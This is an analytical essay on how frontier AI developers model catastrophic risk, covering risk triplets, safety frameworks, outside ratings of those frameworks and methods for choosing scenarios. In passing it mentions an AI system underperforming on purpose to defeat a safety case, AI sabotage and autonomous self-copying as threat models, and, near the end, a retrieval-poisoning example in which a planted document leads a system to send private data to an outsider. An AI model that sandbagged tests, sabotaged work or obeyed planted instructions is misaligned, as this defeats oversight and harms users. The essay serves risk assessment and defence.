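# Risk modelling for frontier AI: what a sufficiently detailed threat model contains

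## What a risk model is and how AI developers use one

A risk model describes the steps by which a source of danger could lead to harm, often with estimates of how likely and how large that harm would be. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have used such models for decades, and banks and insurers also use them. Their application to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, is newer. Since 2023, the companies that build these systems have published policies on the severe harms they want to prevent. These are chiefly the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons or to attack computer networks, and damage from AI systems that act against their operators' intentions. Such policies are usually based on some account of how the harm would happen, and even a short account of this kind is a risk model.

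### Hazard, likelihood and harm

A hazard is a source of possible harm. In an AI system, it may be a capability, such as finding unknown flaws in software, or a tendency, such as deceiving the people who supervise it. Harm is the damage itself, such as deaths or a hospital left unable to operate. The likelihood that a hazard leads to harm is a separate quantity.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrated the difference with the ocean, which is a hazard whatever anyone does. Somebody who crosses it in a rowboat runs a great risk, and a passenger on the liner Queen Elizabeth a small one, because the ship is a safeguard. They wrote this as

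risk = hazard / safeguards

The formula is meant to illustrate the idea, not to calculate a number. Adding safeguards reduces the risk but never brings it to zero. Knowing about a hazard also counts as a safeguard, because a driver who knows there is a hole around the corner is in less danger than one who does not.

A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. Each way that events could go is a scenario. For each scenario the analyst writes down a description *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

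R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Suppose an analyst identifies three ways in which criminals with an AI system could attack a hospital group, at most one of which will happen in a given year. In this invented example, the group has a 10% chance of losing $1 million, a 2% chance of losing $20 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $1 billion. Adding the probabilities, starting with the worst case, gives a 0.1% chance of losing $1 billion, a 2.1% chance of losing at least $20 million and a 12.1% chance of losing at least $1 million. Plotted on a graph, these points trace what Kaplan and Garrick called a risk curve. The analyst could also multiply each probability by its loss and add the results to get an expected loss of $1.5 million a year. Kaplan and Garrick objected to using the expected loss alone. The example shows why, since two-thirds of the $1.5 million comes from an event that will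 probably never happen but would ruin the group if it did.

No list of scenarios is complete. A critic of the Reactor Safety Study, a well-known American analysis of nuclear accidents, could say that the scenarios it listed were less worrying than the ones nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this criticism and added a last row to the list for "other" scenarios. The analyst has to estimate and defend a probability for this row, even though the row doesn't identify the missing scenarios.

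Nobody can get such a number by counting past cases, because there are so few. Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency, the result of repeated trials, from probability, which measures how confident someone is given what they know. If a basket holds coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, the probability of blindly drawing number 632 or lower is 0.632. Someone who gives a one-off event the same probability is as confident that it will happen as they would be of that draw. AI risk estimates rely heavily on probability in this sense. Two people who know different things can therefore honestly report different risks. In another of Kaplan and Garrick's examples, a man who doesn't know there is a rattlesnake in his mailbox sees no risk in reaching for his letters.

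### How a safety framework works

The developers' policies are generally called safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine.

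The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the developers' industry body, calls the common design "if-then". The developer first works out how its AI systems might contribute to a catastrophe. From that it derives a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the danger would rise markedly, and tests new systems against it. If a system reaches the threshold, the developer has to add safeguards before release, and sometimes before further training. Typical safeguards are filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system and let anyone who holds them run it. The developer then judges whether the safeguards reduce the danger enough for release or further training to go ahead.

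OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the wording METR reproduces, a system at the "High" threshold could significantly increase an existing kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A system at the "Critical" threshold could create a kind of danger with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time. It judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That judgement triggered the requirement for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists different safeguards for each stage: isolated test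 environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

Linking the "if" to the "then" requires a risk model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) assigns a measurable quantity to each side. A key risk indicator, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks, is a proxy for the danger, and a key control indicator, such as the success rate of a filter, is a proxy for the protection. The minimum strength of the protection depends on how much risk the developer will tolerate and how high it lets the score go. Because neither indicator measures harm, the developer can only work out that minimum by tracing what people would do with the system and what damage would result.

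Developers revise these policies often. In April 2026, Google DeepMind updated the post explaining its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) with a further set of "tracked" capability levels in some domains. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps capability thresholds but separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends to the industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations on its own. It does commit to a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its threat models, the evidence on each AI system, the safeguards and the remaining risk, which makes the report much closer to a risk model than a list of test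 results would be.

The tests have become harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective assessment than the company would like.

### Why a test score is not a risk

Two AI systems could each solve 70% of a set of hacking tasks but differ in access, actors and defences. Suppose only the vetted security staff of a few banks can use the first, and the developer logs every request. Anyone, including criminal groups that usually target small hospitals with outdated software, can download the second, remove its filters and run it unobserved.

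A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, cite it from work by Wisakanto and colleagues:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

Both systems have the capability, so the first factor is 1 for each. Suppose the guarded system has a 1% chance of being misused within a year, and that misuse has a 10% chance of leading to serious harm. For the open system, suppose these figures are 50% and 40%. The resulting probabilities of serious harm are 0.1% and 20%, a 200-fold difference. These figures are invented, and a more capable system would probably raise the later factors as well, but those factors cannot be worked out from the capability score alone. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI,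 conclude that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, whose output is in units of likelihood and harm. The Frontier Model Forum also accepts that a system that has crossed a capability threshold will not necessarily cause harm where the developer plans to deploy it.

### Baseline and uplift

Criminals attacked hospitals before AI could help them, so estimating the risk that AI adds requires a baseline, which is the risk of a scenario when AI plays no part in it or a negligible one. Uplift is the increase that comes from using AI. If an attack has a 2% chance of succeeding in a given year without AI and a 3% chance with it, the uplift is one percentage point. The same change is a 50% increase, which sounds far worse, so a careful analyst reports both the 2% and the 3%. Developers often use "uplift" to mean what AI adds to a person's ability, such as a novice's chance of completing a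 laboratory procedure, which does not translate directly into more harm.

Developers measure uplift against different baselines. The wording below for OpenAI and Google DeepMind comes from METR, Anthropic's comes from its own policy, and the rest comes from the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 survey.

| Developer | Point of comparison |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (biological and chemical, High) | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
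| Anthropic (novel chemical and biological weapons) | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind (weapons of mass destruction, version 3.0) | No generative AI |
| Microsoft | Tools and information available now, including AI models with downloadable weights |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models |
| Amazon | Other publicly available research and existing tools |

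A fixed date gives every later system the same baseline. The Forum objects that it could handicap a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that threats change over the years for reasons unrelated to AI. The alternative is to compare each release with whatever is already available, but this allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If a rule demanded safeguards only when a new system added a full percentage point to the risk, ten systems in a row that each added half a point would never trigger it, although the risk would have risen by five points.

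Some developers combine a fixed baseline with a moving one. OpenAI judges biological capability against a 2021 baseline but may relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a comparable system without comparable protections, provided it can confirm that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, when a comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to proceed. A fixed baseline shows how much danger AI has added since a given year, while a moving one shows only what the latest release adds, so an uplift figure is hard to interpret unless the analyst names the baseline.

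### Threat models and safety cases

Touzet and colleagues treat threat models as a sub-category of risk models, centred on an adversary who intends harm, such as a terrorist group or a criminal gang. They note that some standards use the term more widely, and developers do too. Anthropic, for example, uses "threat models" for the specific ways its AI systems might pose threats, including sabotage by an AI system that no hostile person has directed.

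A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its author makes a claim, splits it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For example, the claim that an AI system cannot help criminals hack into a hospital might rest on the smaller claim that the system fails at the necessary hacking tasks, with a test result as evidence. The author then looks for "defeaters", conditions under which the argument would fail, such as the test being too easy or the system underperforming on purpose.

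A safety case resembles a risk model, but Touzet and colleagues explain that its writer looks for the minimum evidence that makes the claim of safety credible, whereas a risk modeller follows events from hazard to harm and tries to find all the important routes. Safety cases also often replace an untestable claim with a related testable one, which may leave out the real path to harm. Touzet and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that a convincing argument for safety can hide unexamined failures. They do not want to abolish safety cases. A developer who claims in a safety case to have identified and estimated every key hazard can offer a risk model as evidence.

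### Four properties of depth

Two risk models can both contain answers to Kaplan and Garrick's three questions and still differ greatly in depth. They can differ in how many scenarios they cover, how much causal detail they include for each scenario, how much evidence supports each step, and how fully they state their uncertainty.

A risk model has good coverage when it includes the scenarios that account for most of the risk, gives reasons for leaving others out and allows for some that nobody foresaw. A model of biological misuse that covers only novices using known pathogens does not help estimate the risk from a well-funded team with a new pathogen, however well it analyses the novices.

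Touzet and colleagues give a usable test of whether a scenario has enough causal detail. A well-formed scenario names the initial hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order (including human actions), the points where a barrier may hold or fail, and the final harm. "AI helps criminals attack hospitals" fails this test. In a fuller version, a gang gets past the AI system's filters, finds a flaw in a hospital's software, enters the network and encrypts the records. The backups then fail, the emergency department closes, and patients die on the longer journey to another hospital. Analysts can draw such chains as fault trees and event trees, though the detail matters more than how it is drawn.

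Each of those steps needs its own evidence. A hacking benchmark is evidence about finding the flaw but not about whether the backups work, for which records of past attacks would be more useful. Where no data exist, the analyst has to ask experts. A model can look much better founded than it is if it has excellent measurements at one step and guesses that aren't labelled as guesses at the others.

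Touzet and colleagues reproduce a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell for how explicitly an analysis treats uncertainty. At level 0, the analyst has only identified a hazard. Level 1 gives a worst case, level 2 a plausible upper bound, and level 3 a single best estimate. Level 4 gives a full curve of probabilities for different amounts of damage, and level 5 gives a family of curves whose spread shows how far experts or data sources disagree. A risk model doesn't have to use numbers, and Touzet and colleagues warn that people give precise-looking figures too much weight. Even so, "between 0.5% and 10% a year, mainly because experts disagree about whether criminals could evade the filters" is more useful than "3% a year", because it shows that the filters are the next thing to test.

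## Why outside assessors find current risk models shallow

Since 2025, four outside groups have assessed how AI developers handle severe risks. All four found that developers test what their AI systems can do but describe only loosely how those abilities would lead to harm.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks for SaferAI against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from Campos and colleagues' framework, which borrows from aviation, nuclear power and banking. They cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process, with equal weight for each area. A company scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the matter and 100% if it meets the highest standard, and "we may consider" earns less than "we will". Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for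 Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that copied the industry's best provision on every criterion would score 51%. The scores measure only what companies have written in their frameworks, so a company can earn credit for a badly designed process and lose it for a good one that it keeps private.

Seven experts graded nine companies in six domains for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave them public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and survey answers from five of the companies. Each expert graded the domains they knew and chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the results. Anthropic came first with a C+ and Mistral last with an F. The overall grades partly reflect policy positions, since one of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a call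 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The grades for single domains are therefore more informative about risk models.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, compares documents from five companies with practice in older safety fields such as nuclear power and oil. The comparison relies on close reading and gives no scores. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superhuman AI, published the essay, but the views are those of the three writers alone.

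The newest assessment appeared in September 2026. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They list four faults in current practice:

- Developers measure capabilities, which are not risks.
- Safety cases don't cover the whole range of risks.
- Scenarios and numerical estimates come from separate pieces of work.
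- The methods are too static for a threat that changes as attackers and defenders adapt.

The four critical verdicts are not independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI helped to write both the ratings and the workshop paper, and Papadatos also helped to write the framework from which the ratings take their criteria. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess safety frameworks, although its own experts set the grades. SaferAI discloses in its ratings that it also contributed to the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%. The MIRI essay is the only one of the four with no evident tie to SaferAI, and it starts from the most pessimistic view of AI.

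### Capability tests in place of risk estimates

Jackson and colleagues, like Touzet and colleagues, object that a capability score does not measure risk. They point out that nobody can use the score to judge whether safeguards are proportionate to the danger. They add that benchmarks are imperfect even as measures of capability, because one score can mix several abilities and many systems now score close to the maximum.

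A developer could fill part of this gap by publishing a risk tolerance, the largest risk it is prepared to accept. Stelling and colleagues found no company that expresses its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. Its definition therefore gives no basis for treating an AI system with a 10% chance of causing a disaster of that size within a year differently from one with a one-in-a-million chance. xAI sets its figure at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. It also gives no probability, and it has no equivalent figure for loss of control.

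The thresholds that trigger safeguards are also vague. Many companies refer to "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful, and eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is one of the few exceptions. It includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. No company set a measurable target for its protections against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to evade its filters. Without such figures, a company can't show that its safeguards keep the remaining risk within its tolerance, and none of the twelve did.

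The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ in its Risk Assessment domain, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, and failed the other four companies. The domain's six indicators cover capability tests, the methods used to draw out a system's full ability, human uplift trials, independent review of the company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. None of them measures whether the company has traced a path to harm or estimated its likelihood. The grades therefore mostly reflect testing, and a company could earn an A without having a risk model.

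The reviewers found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models the index covers. In these trials, researchers compare how well people perform a dangerous task, or a safe substitute for it, with and without AI. The gap is important because, of all the usual tests, uplift trials come closest to measuring a quantity that a risk model needs.

Developers can reply that capability is what people can measure at present, and the critics' own work partly supports them. Jackson and colleagues write that experts do not agree on what counts as the state of the art in AI risk modelling. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires "state of the art" methods without defining them. Nuclear engineers' method assumes that people can specify in advance how a system might fail, which they cannot do for an AI system with thousands of uses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk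 Management* (2026), a literature review, notes that existing risk management standards predate frontier AI, but also warns that new AI safety practices may undermine sound risk management. In the SaferAI ratings, a company that copied every best practice would score 75% for governance but only 28% for risk analysis, which suggests that good methods for risk analysis are still scarce.

This reply explains why developers publish few numbers but not why they leave out steps, since a company can write down who would attack, what they would attack and which defences would have to fail without estimating any probabilities. Jackson and colleagues argue that this work is useful even before anyone adds figures, because it exposes assumptions and shows where evidence is missing. Although xAI scored only 16% overall, it published five concrete steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological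 or chemical weapon, which Stelling and colleagues rate as the best practice in the industry. Outsiders can also test the claim that numbers are out of reach, because SaferAI researchers have published numerical models of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

### Risks missing from the list

A safety case can be sound and still leave out most of the danger. A developer might show convincingly that its system can't write malware that gets past a bank's defences, while criminals use the same system to impersonate the bank's customers. The fault that Jackson and colleagues describe is treating a safety case as though it covered every risk, which it isn't meant to do.

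Collman and colleagues develop this criticism furthest. They compare a developer to someone crossing a minefield, who has to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and allow for the ones they can't yet detect. They judge that companies make some attempt to avoid known dangers, do less to improve detection, and largely neglect the dangers they can't detect. Oil companies, by contrast, use investigations of accidents and near misses to turn unknown risks into documented ones, each with a plan or a manager's signature. NASA often publishes its estimate of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would halt.

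Collman and colleagues' best example is Google DeepMind, which looked for the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then the minimal set of capabilities each path requires. They argue that there may be no such set. An AI system could help someone engineer a pathogen because it has practical knowledge of biology, because it can learn almost any skill, or because it is very good at planning and delegating work. A test of biological knowledge would miss a system whose strength was planning.

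Collman and colleagues also found a contradiction in Anthropic's policy of March 2025. Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any threat model with a substantial amount of risk, but it left out highly persuasive AI because it did not yet understand that capability well enough. Collman and colleagues would have accepted an argument that the risk from persuasion was below some stated percentage. They did not accept lack of understanding as a reason to leave it out, since a poorly understood risk may be large.

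In the SaferAI ratings, Stelling and colleagues gave every company between 0% and 10% for finding risks that nobody has yet identified. Amazon and G42 mention that red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) may reveal new dangers, but neither describes a process designed to find them. OpenAI promised in 2023 to search continually for unknown categories of catastrophic risk, but Stelling and colleagues found no such process in its later framework. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they exclude certain risks. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers likewise complained of "no discussion of how risks are chosen".

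Some developers explain why they leave a risk out. Cohere leaves out the risk from AI systems that act or copy themselves autonomously, arguing that studies of how likely such harm is lack mature methods and often lack clear threat models. Outsiders can check this claim by reading the studies. But weak research is a reason to assign the risk a wide range of uncertainty, and Cohere instead leaves it out.

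Collman and colleagues want developers to publish an estimate of total risk that includes dangers nobody has thought of, which is the "other" row in Kaplan and Garrick's list. They accept that the figure would be a guess, but argue that others can at least challenge a published guess, whereas leaving the row out amounts to treating the risk as small enough to ignore. They also expect honest figures to show that further scaling is reckless, because they believe superintelligence would most likely end in disaster. A reader can reject that forecast and still accept that an omitted risk needs a value. All five companies have since revised the documents that Collman and colleagues read, and Google DeepMind has added manipulation to its framework.

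### Scenarios without numbers and numbers without scenarios

Jackson and colleagues describe how the people who write risk scenarios and the people who estimate quantities rarely work on the same thing. As a result, the estimators measure whatever they have data for, whether or not it matters to the outcome, and decision-makers can't tell from the scenarios which danger is most likely.

In its framework, Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high but does not apply the ratings to scenarios. Nvidia calculates risk by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, but Stelling and colleagues found no link between this formula and any account of how harm would occur. Meta and xAI do have scenarios, and they received the highest scores on the criteria for risk modelling, at 41% and 31%. The other companies scored between 4% and 29%. No company published a probability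 or severity for any scenario, and none committed to revising its risk models when red-teaming finds something new.

Meta scored highest, so one of the threat scenarios in its 2025 framework, reprinted by Stelling and colleagues, gives a fair picture of good practice at the time. In this scenario, an AI system breaks into a large company's network with no human help at any stage, even though the company has installed all available security updates and requires a second proof of identity at login. Meta names success at difficult "capture the flag" challenges as the capability that would make this possible. In these exercises, players break into deliberately flawed systems to find a hidden piece of text.

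The table lists the steps such an attack would need. "Stated" means Meta describes the step, "assumed" means the scenario depends on it without explaining it, and "omitted" means the entry doesn't mention it.

| Step | Mark | What Meta's entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system has the capability | Stated | It solves hard hacking exercises as well as a professional |
| Skill in exercises carries over to real networks | Assumed | The exercises are the only measure given |
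| Someone decides to attack | Omitted | No type of attacker, motive or number of attempts |
| The attacker gains use of the AI system | Omitted | Nothing on access, filters or monitoring |
| The attacker picks a target | Stated | A large, well-protected company |
| The AI system gets into the network | Assumed | "Network infiltration", with no way in |
| It spreads, gains higher permissions, and finds and copies data | Stated | A list of techniques, not in causal order |
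| Defenders fail to notice or stop it | Omitted | Protections before the attack, but no response during it |
| The attacker reaches a goal | Stated | Ransom, or theft of valuable intellectual property |
| The victim and others suffer losses | Omitted | No amount, and no account of who bears the loss |

The assumption about hacking exercises matters most. The designer of an exercise puts a flaw in it, and usually nobody tries to throw the player out. The company in Meta's scenario has fixed every flaw that has a known fix, so the AI system would need to find an unknown flaw, steal a password or trick an employee. Each of these abilities needs different tests and safeguards. Meta does not specify which method the system would use, so readers cannot judge whether the exercises test the right ability.

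The scenario also stops too early, at the break-in, but the harm depends on what happens next. After the same break-in, one company might restore its files from backups by the next morning while another loses the designs for its main product. Meta does make one useful comparison with a world without AI by requiring that the attack be much cheaper than hiring criminals to do it, or very quick. But it gives no figure for cost or speed, and doesn't estimate how often such attacks would be tried or succeed.

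Developers have a serious reason to keep some of this private, because a detailed threat model can help an attacker. In biology especially, a document that explained where amateurs usually fail, and which of those failures AI could correct, would be close to a set of instructions. In Meta's scenario, the same argument could justify leaving out the way into the network or the methods for getting past the AI system's filters. It doesn't justify leaving out the type of attacker, the size of the loss or a rough likelihood, none of which would help anyone carry out the attack. An outsider can therefore check the case for secrecy in part, by asking whether a criminal could use each missing item, but can't tell whether the items withheld for good reason exist in a private version.

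### Models that stand still

A risk estimate can become outdated even if the AI system stays the same. A given level of hacking skill becomes less dangerous if hospitals use AI to find and repair flaws in their software, and more dangerous if criminal groups learn to run hundreds of attacks at once. Jackson and colleagues argue that methods designed for stable, closed systems work poorly when attackers and defenders adapt to each other.

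Developers repeat their capability tests but pay far less attention to the rest of the path to harm. The version of Anthropic's safety policy that SaferAI rated tied new tests both to fixed intervals and to increases in computing power, and scored 100% on that criterion. Naver, a South Korean internet company, tests every three months or whenever performance has risen sixfold. However, nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for tracking outside changes, such as attackers' growing skills or the falling cost of getting dangerous results from a model. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50%, because it considers information from beyond the tests, and Meta received 25% for recognising that money may become less of an obstacle to misuse.

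Companies do follow one outside change, their competitors' releases. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate that they consider their models' risk relative to that of competitors' models. Such comparisons can lead to what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", and Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken across the industry. A company that updates its risk model for competitors' releases but not for attackers' skills will tend to revise its risk estimate in favour of release.

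An assessment can also miss a stage of a system's use because of its timing. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and it acknowledged that staff had been using the system widely for some time before the testing finished. The Future of Life Institute concluded that the risks during this period went largely unexamined. Outsiders can't tell whether the other companies have the same gap.

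### The work that companies keep private

Some of what the critics call missing may exist in internal documents, since frameworks are short public texts and a company may have far longer threat models that it hasn't published. Both scoring exercises acknowledge this. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company with strong private practices can score below one with weak practices and better documents, and the Future of Life Institute says that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice.

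An outsider can't check from public sources whether a company has done more risk modelling than it has published, and a company's private practice can also be worse than its published text. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the document in which developers usually report them. A general assurance that more work exists should therefore change an outsider's view of a company very little.

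What a company writes in its framework also matters for enforcement, because regulators can't hold a company to a threat model they haven't seen. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies supply theirs to the EU's AI Office. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks work better for a company's own planning than for letting others hold it to account.

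Outside reviewers with access to the full, private threat model could compare it with the public version and report whether it contains the missing steps. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has sections on what the company may remove from its published Risk Reports, how it selects external reviewers and what access they receive. In July 2026, one of the Future of Life Institute's experts still found that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint" in its risk assessment.

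### Which frameworks have improved

The evidence of improvement is strongest for Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) to B- in the July 2026 edition. Reviewers called it the most detailed framework and mentioned its threat modelling. Meta's overall score rose from 1.10 to 1.32 out of 4.3 between the two editions, and the institute credited it with more detail on identifying risks and on threat models. The reviewers still found Meta's treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate and objected that it did not disclose its thresholds.

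Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned AI systems and internal use, but its grade fell from C+ to C. OpenAI's stayed at C+. In the Risk Assessment domain, Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+. These changes are small, each grade averages a few people's judgements, and the panel gained a member between editions, so a shift of a third of a grade in either direction is weak evidence of change.

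xAI's record is the most mixed. Its score for identifying risks was 5% in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a July 2025 score sheet with criteria like SaferAI's, and 22% in the SaferAI ratings after it had published a final framework that August. Meta fell from 33% to 23% between the same two exercises, which shows how cautiously one should compare them. The final version of xAI's framework also dropped specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

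A framework can also describe risk better while committing the company to less. SaferAI's score of 34% for Anthropic applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which came before the Risk Reports and their external review. Version 3.0 added both, which may help outsiders understand how Anthropic thinks harm could occur, but it withdrew the promise to pause unilaterally if Anthropic's safeguards fell short. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that this withdrawal had weakened safety frameworks across the industry.

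## Choosing which scenarios to model

The ways AI could contribute to harm have no obvious limit, and modelling even one in detail can take weeks, so an analyst has to work from a short list. A scenario left off the list adds nothing to the final estimate, however dangerous it is. Two published methods offer a systematic way to choose. SaferAI's method starts from attackers and their victims, while the method from researchers at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment starts from the AI system itself.

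### Starting from the attacker

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes SaferAI's procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to cyberattacks. The analysts first choose a domain and a unit of harm, which for cyberattacks is dollars of economic damage. They then define each possible attack by its actor, target and vector (the method of attack). They leave out the attacker's intent, because it follows from the actor and vector, and the strength of the defences, because it follows from the target.

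SaferAI starts with existing lists of actors, targets and attack vectors so that other teams can repeat the exercise. The actors come from a scale by the research organisation RAND, which runs from OC1 (amateur attempts by hobbyists) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states). The targets come from official American and British lists of critical infrastructure, and the vectors come from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. SaferAI's example has 560 combinations, the number that five levels of actor, the sixteen sectors on the American list and the study's seven attack types would produce.

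The analysts then group the sectors into four kinds of target: organisations with money or valuable data, targets of state espionage, critical infrastructure, and transport and emergency services. They also replace most of the seven attack types, because a type such as phishing (tricking people with fake messages) is only one step in an attack. With help from cybersecurity experts, they write descriptions of whole attacks instead. They match actors to targets, add the vectors and apply four rules:

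- Prefer attacks that have been common in the past.
- Remove unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.
- Keep only scenarios where AI should make a noticeable difference.
- Remove near-duplicates.

The list also has to reflect the different ways AI can help an attacker. AI may make each attack more likely to succeed, allow more attacks, or enable attacks that were previously impossible. Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the list over several rounds, and nine scenarios remained.

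| Actor | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Organisations with money or data | Phishing and fake business emails |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or data | Buying stolen passwords, then stealing data for extortion |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or data | Stealing passwords with phishing and malware, then selling them |
| OC3 | Organisations with money or data | Flooding online services with traffic |
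| OC3 | Small companies | Ransomware, with theft of data as a second threat |
| OC3 | Large companies | Ransomware, with theft of data as a second threat |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facilities | Moving from office computers to industrial controls, then sabotage |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facilities | Moving from office computers to industrial controls, then sabotage |
| OC5 | Targets of state espionage | Theft of data with malware that keeps changing its form |

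The two pairs of small and large targets test whether AI lets the same attackers take on bigger, better-defended victims. Six of the nine scenarios concern organisations with money or data. None concerns transport or emergency services, which were among the original categories, and a reader can't tell which of the four rules removed that group. The most capable states appear only as spies, so no scenario has them sabotaging a power grid.

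### Starting from the AI system

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate the chance of accidents. They argue that assessors can rarely achieve both breadth and depth, and that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one, so they choose breadth.

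Their assessors work through four categories of what the paper calls aspects:

- Capabilities, such as planning.
- Domain knowledge, such as biochemistry.
- Affordances, meaning the tools, access and surroundings that let the system act, such as an open internet connection.
- Impact domains, the places where harm would occur, such as people's health, the financial system or an ecosystem.

Each category divides into narrower levels, down to individual hazards. The upper levels are meant to be comprehensive, but the individual hazards are only examples, so assessors have to add their own, using catalogues of known attacks, incident databases and suggestions from experts.

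Three techniques help them do this. In bottleneck analysis, the assessor holds every aspect fixed except one and imagines that one at its highest plausible level. Suppose a hospital has an AI assistant that reads patient records and drafts letters. If the assessor changes only its access, imagining that it can also alter prescriptions, they find dangers that a test of its medical knowledge would not reveal.

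The second technique is to distinguish harm that a system causes through skill at something dangerous from harm that it causes by performing a useful task badly. The two can combine, as when a system plans skilfully but overlooks the side effects of its plan. The third technique is to consider what pairs of aspects make possible together. The number of larger groups quickly becomes unmanageable, since fifty aspects form 1,225 pairs but 19,600 groups of three. For larger groups, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend a catalogue of known and imagined threats.

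The assessor then traces paths in both directions. Working forward, they might start with a system that automatically adds outside documents to its reference material. Somebody plants a document with hidden instructions, and the system retrieves it while answering a routine question and sends private data to an outsider. Working backward, they might start with mass manipulation of the public. This requires detailed modelling of people's psychology, which in turn requires strong reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. If the backward search finds a path that the forward search didn't, the first list had a gap.

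### What each method misses and costs

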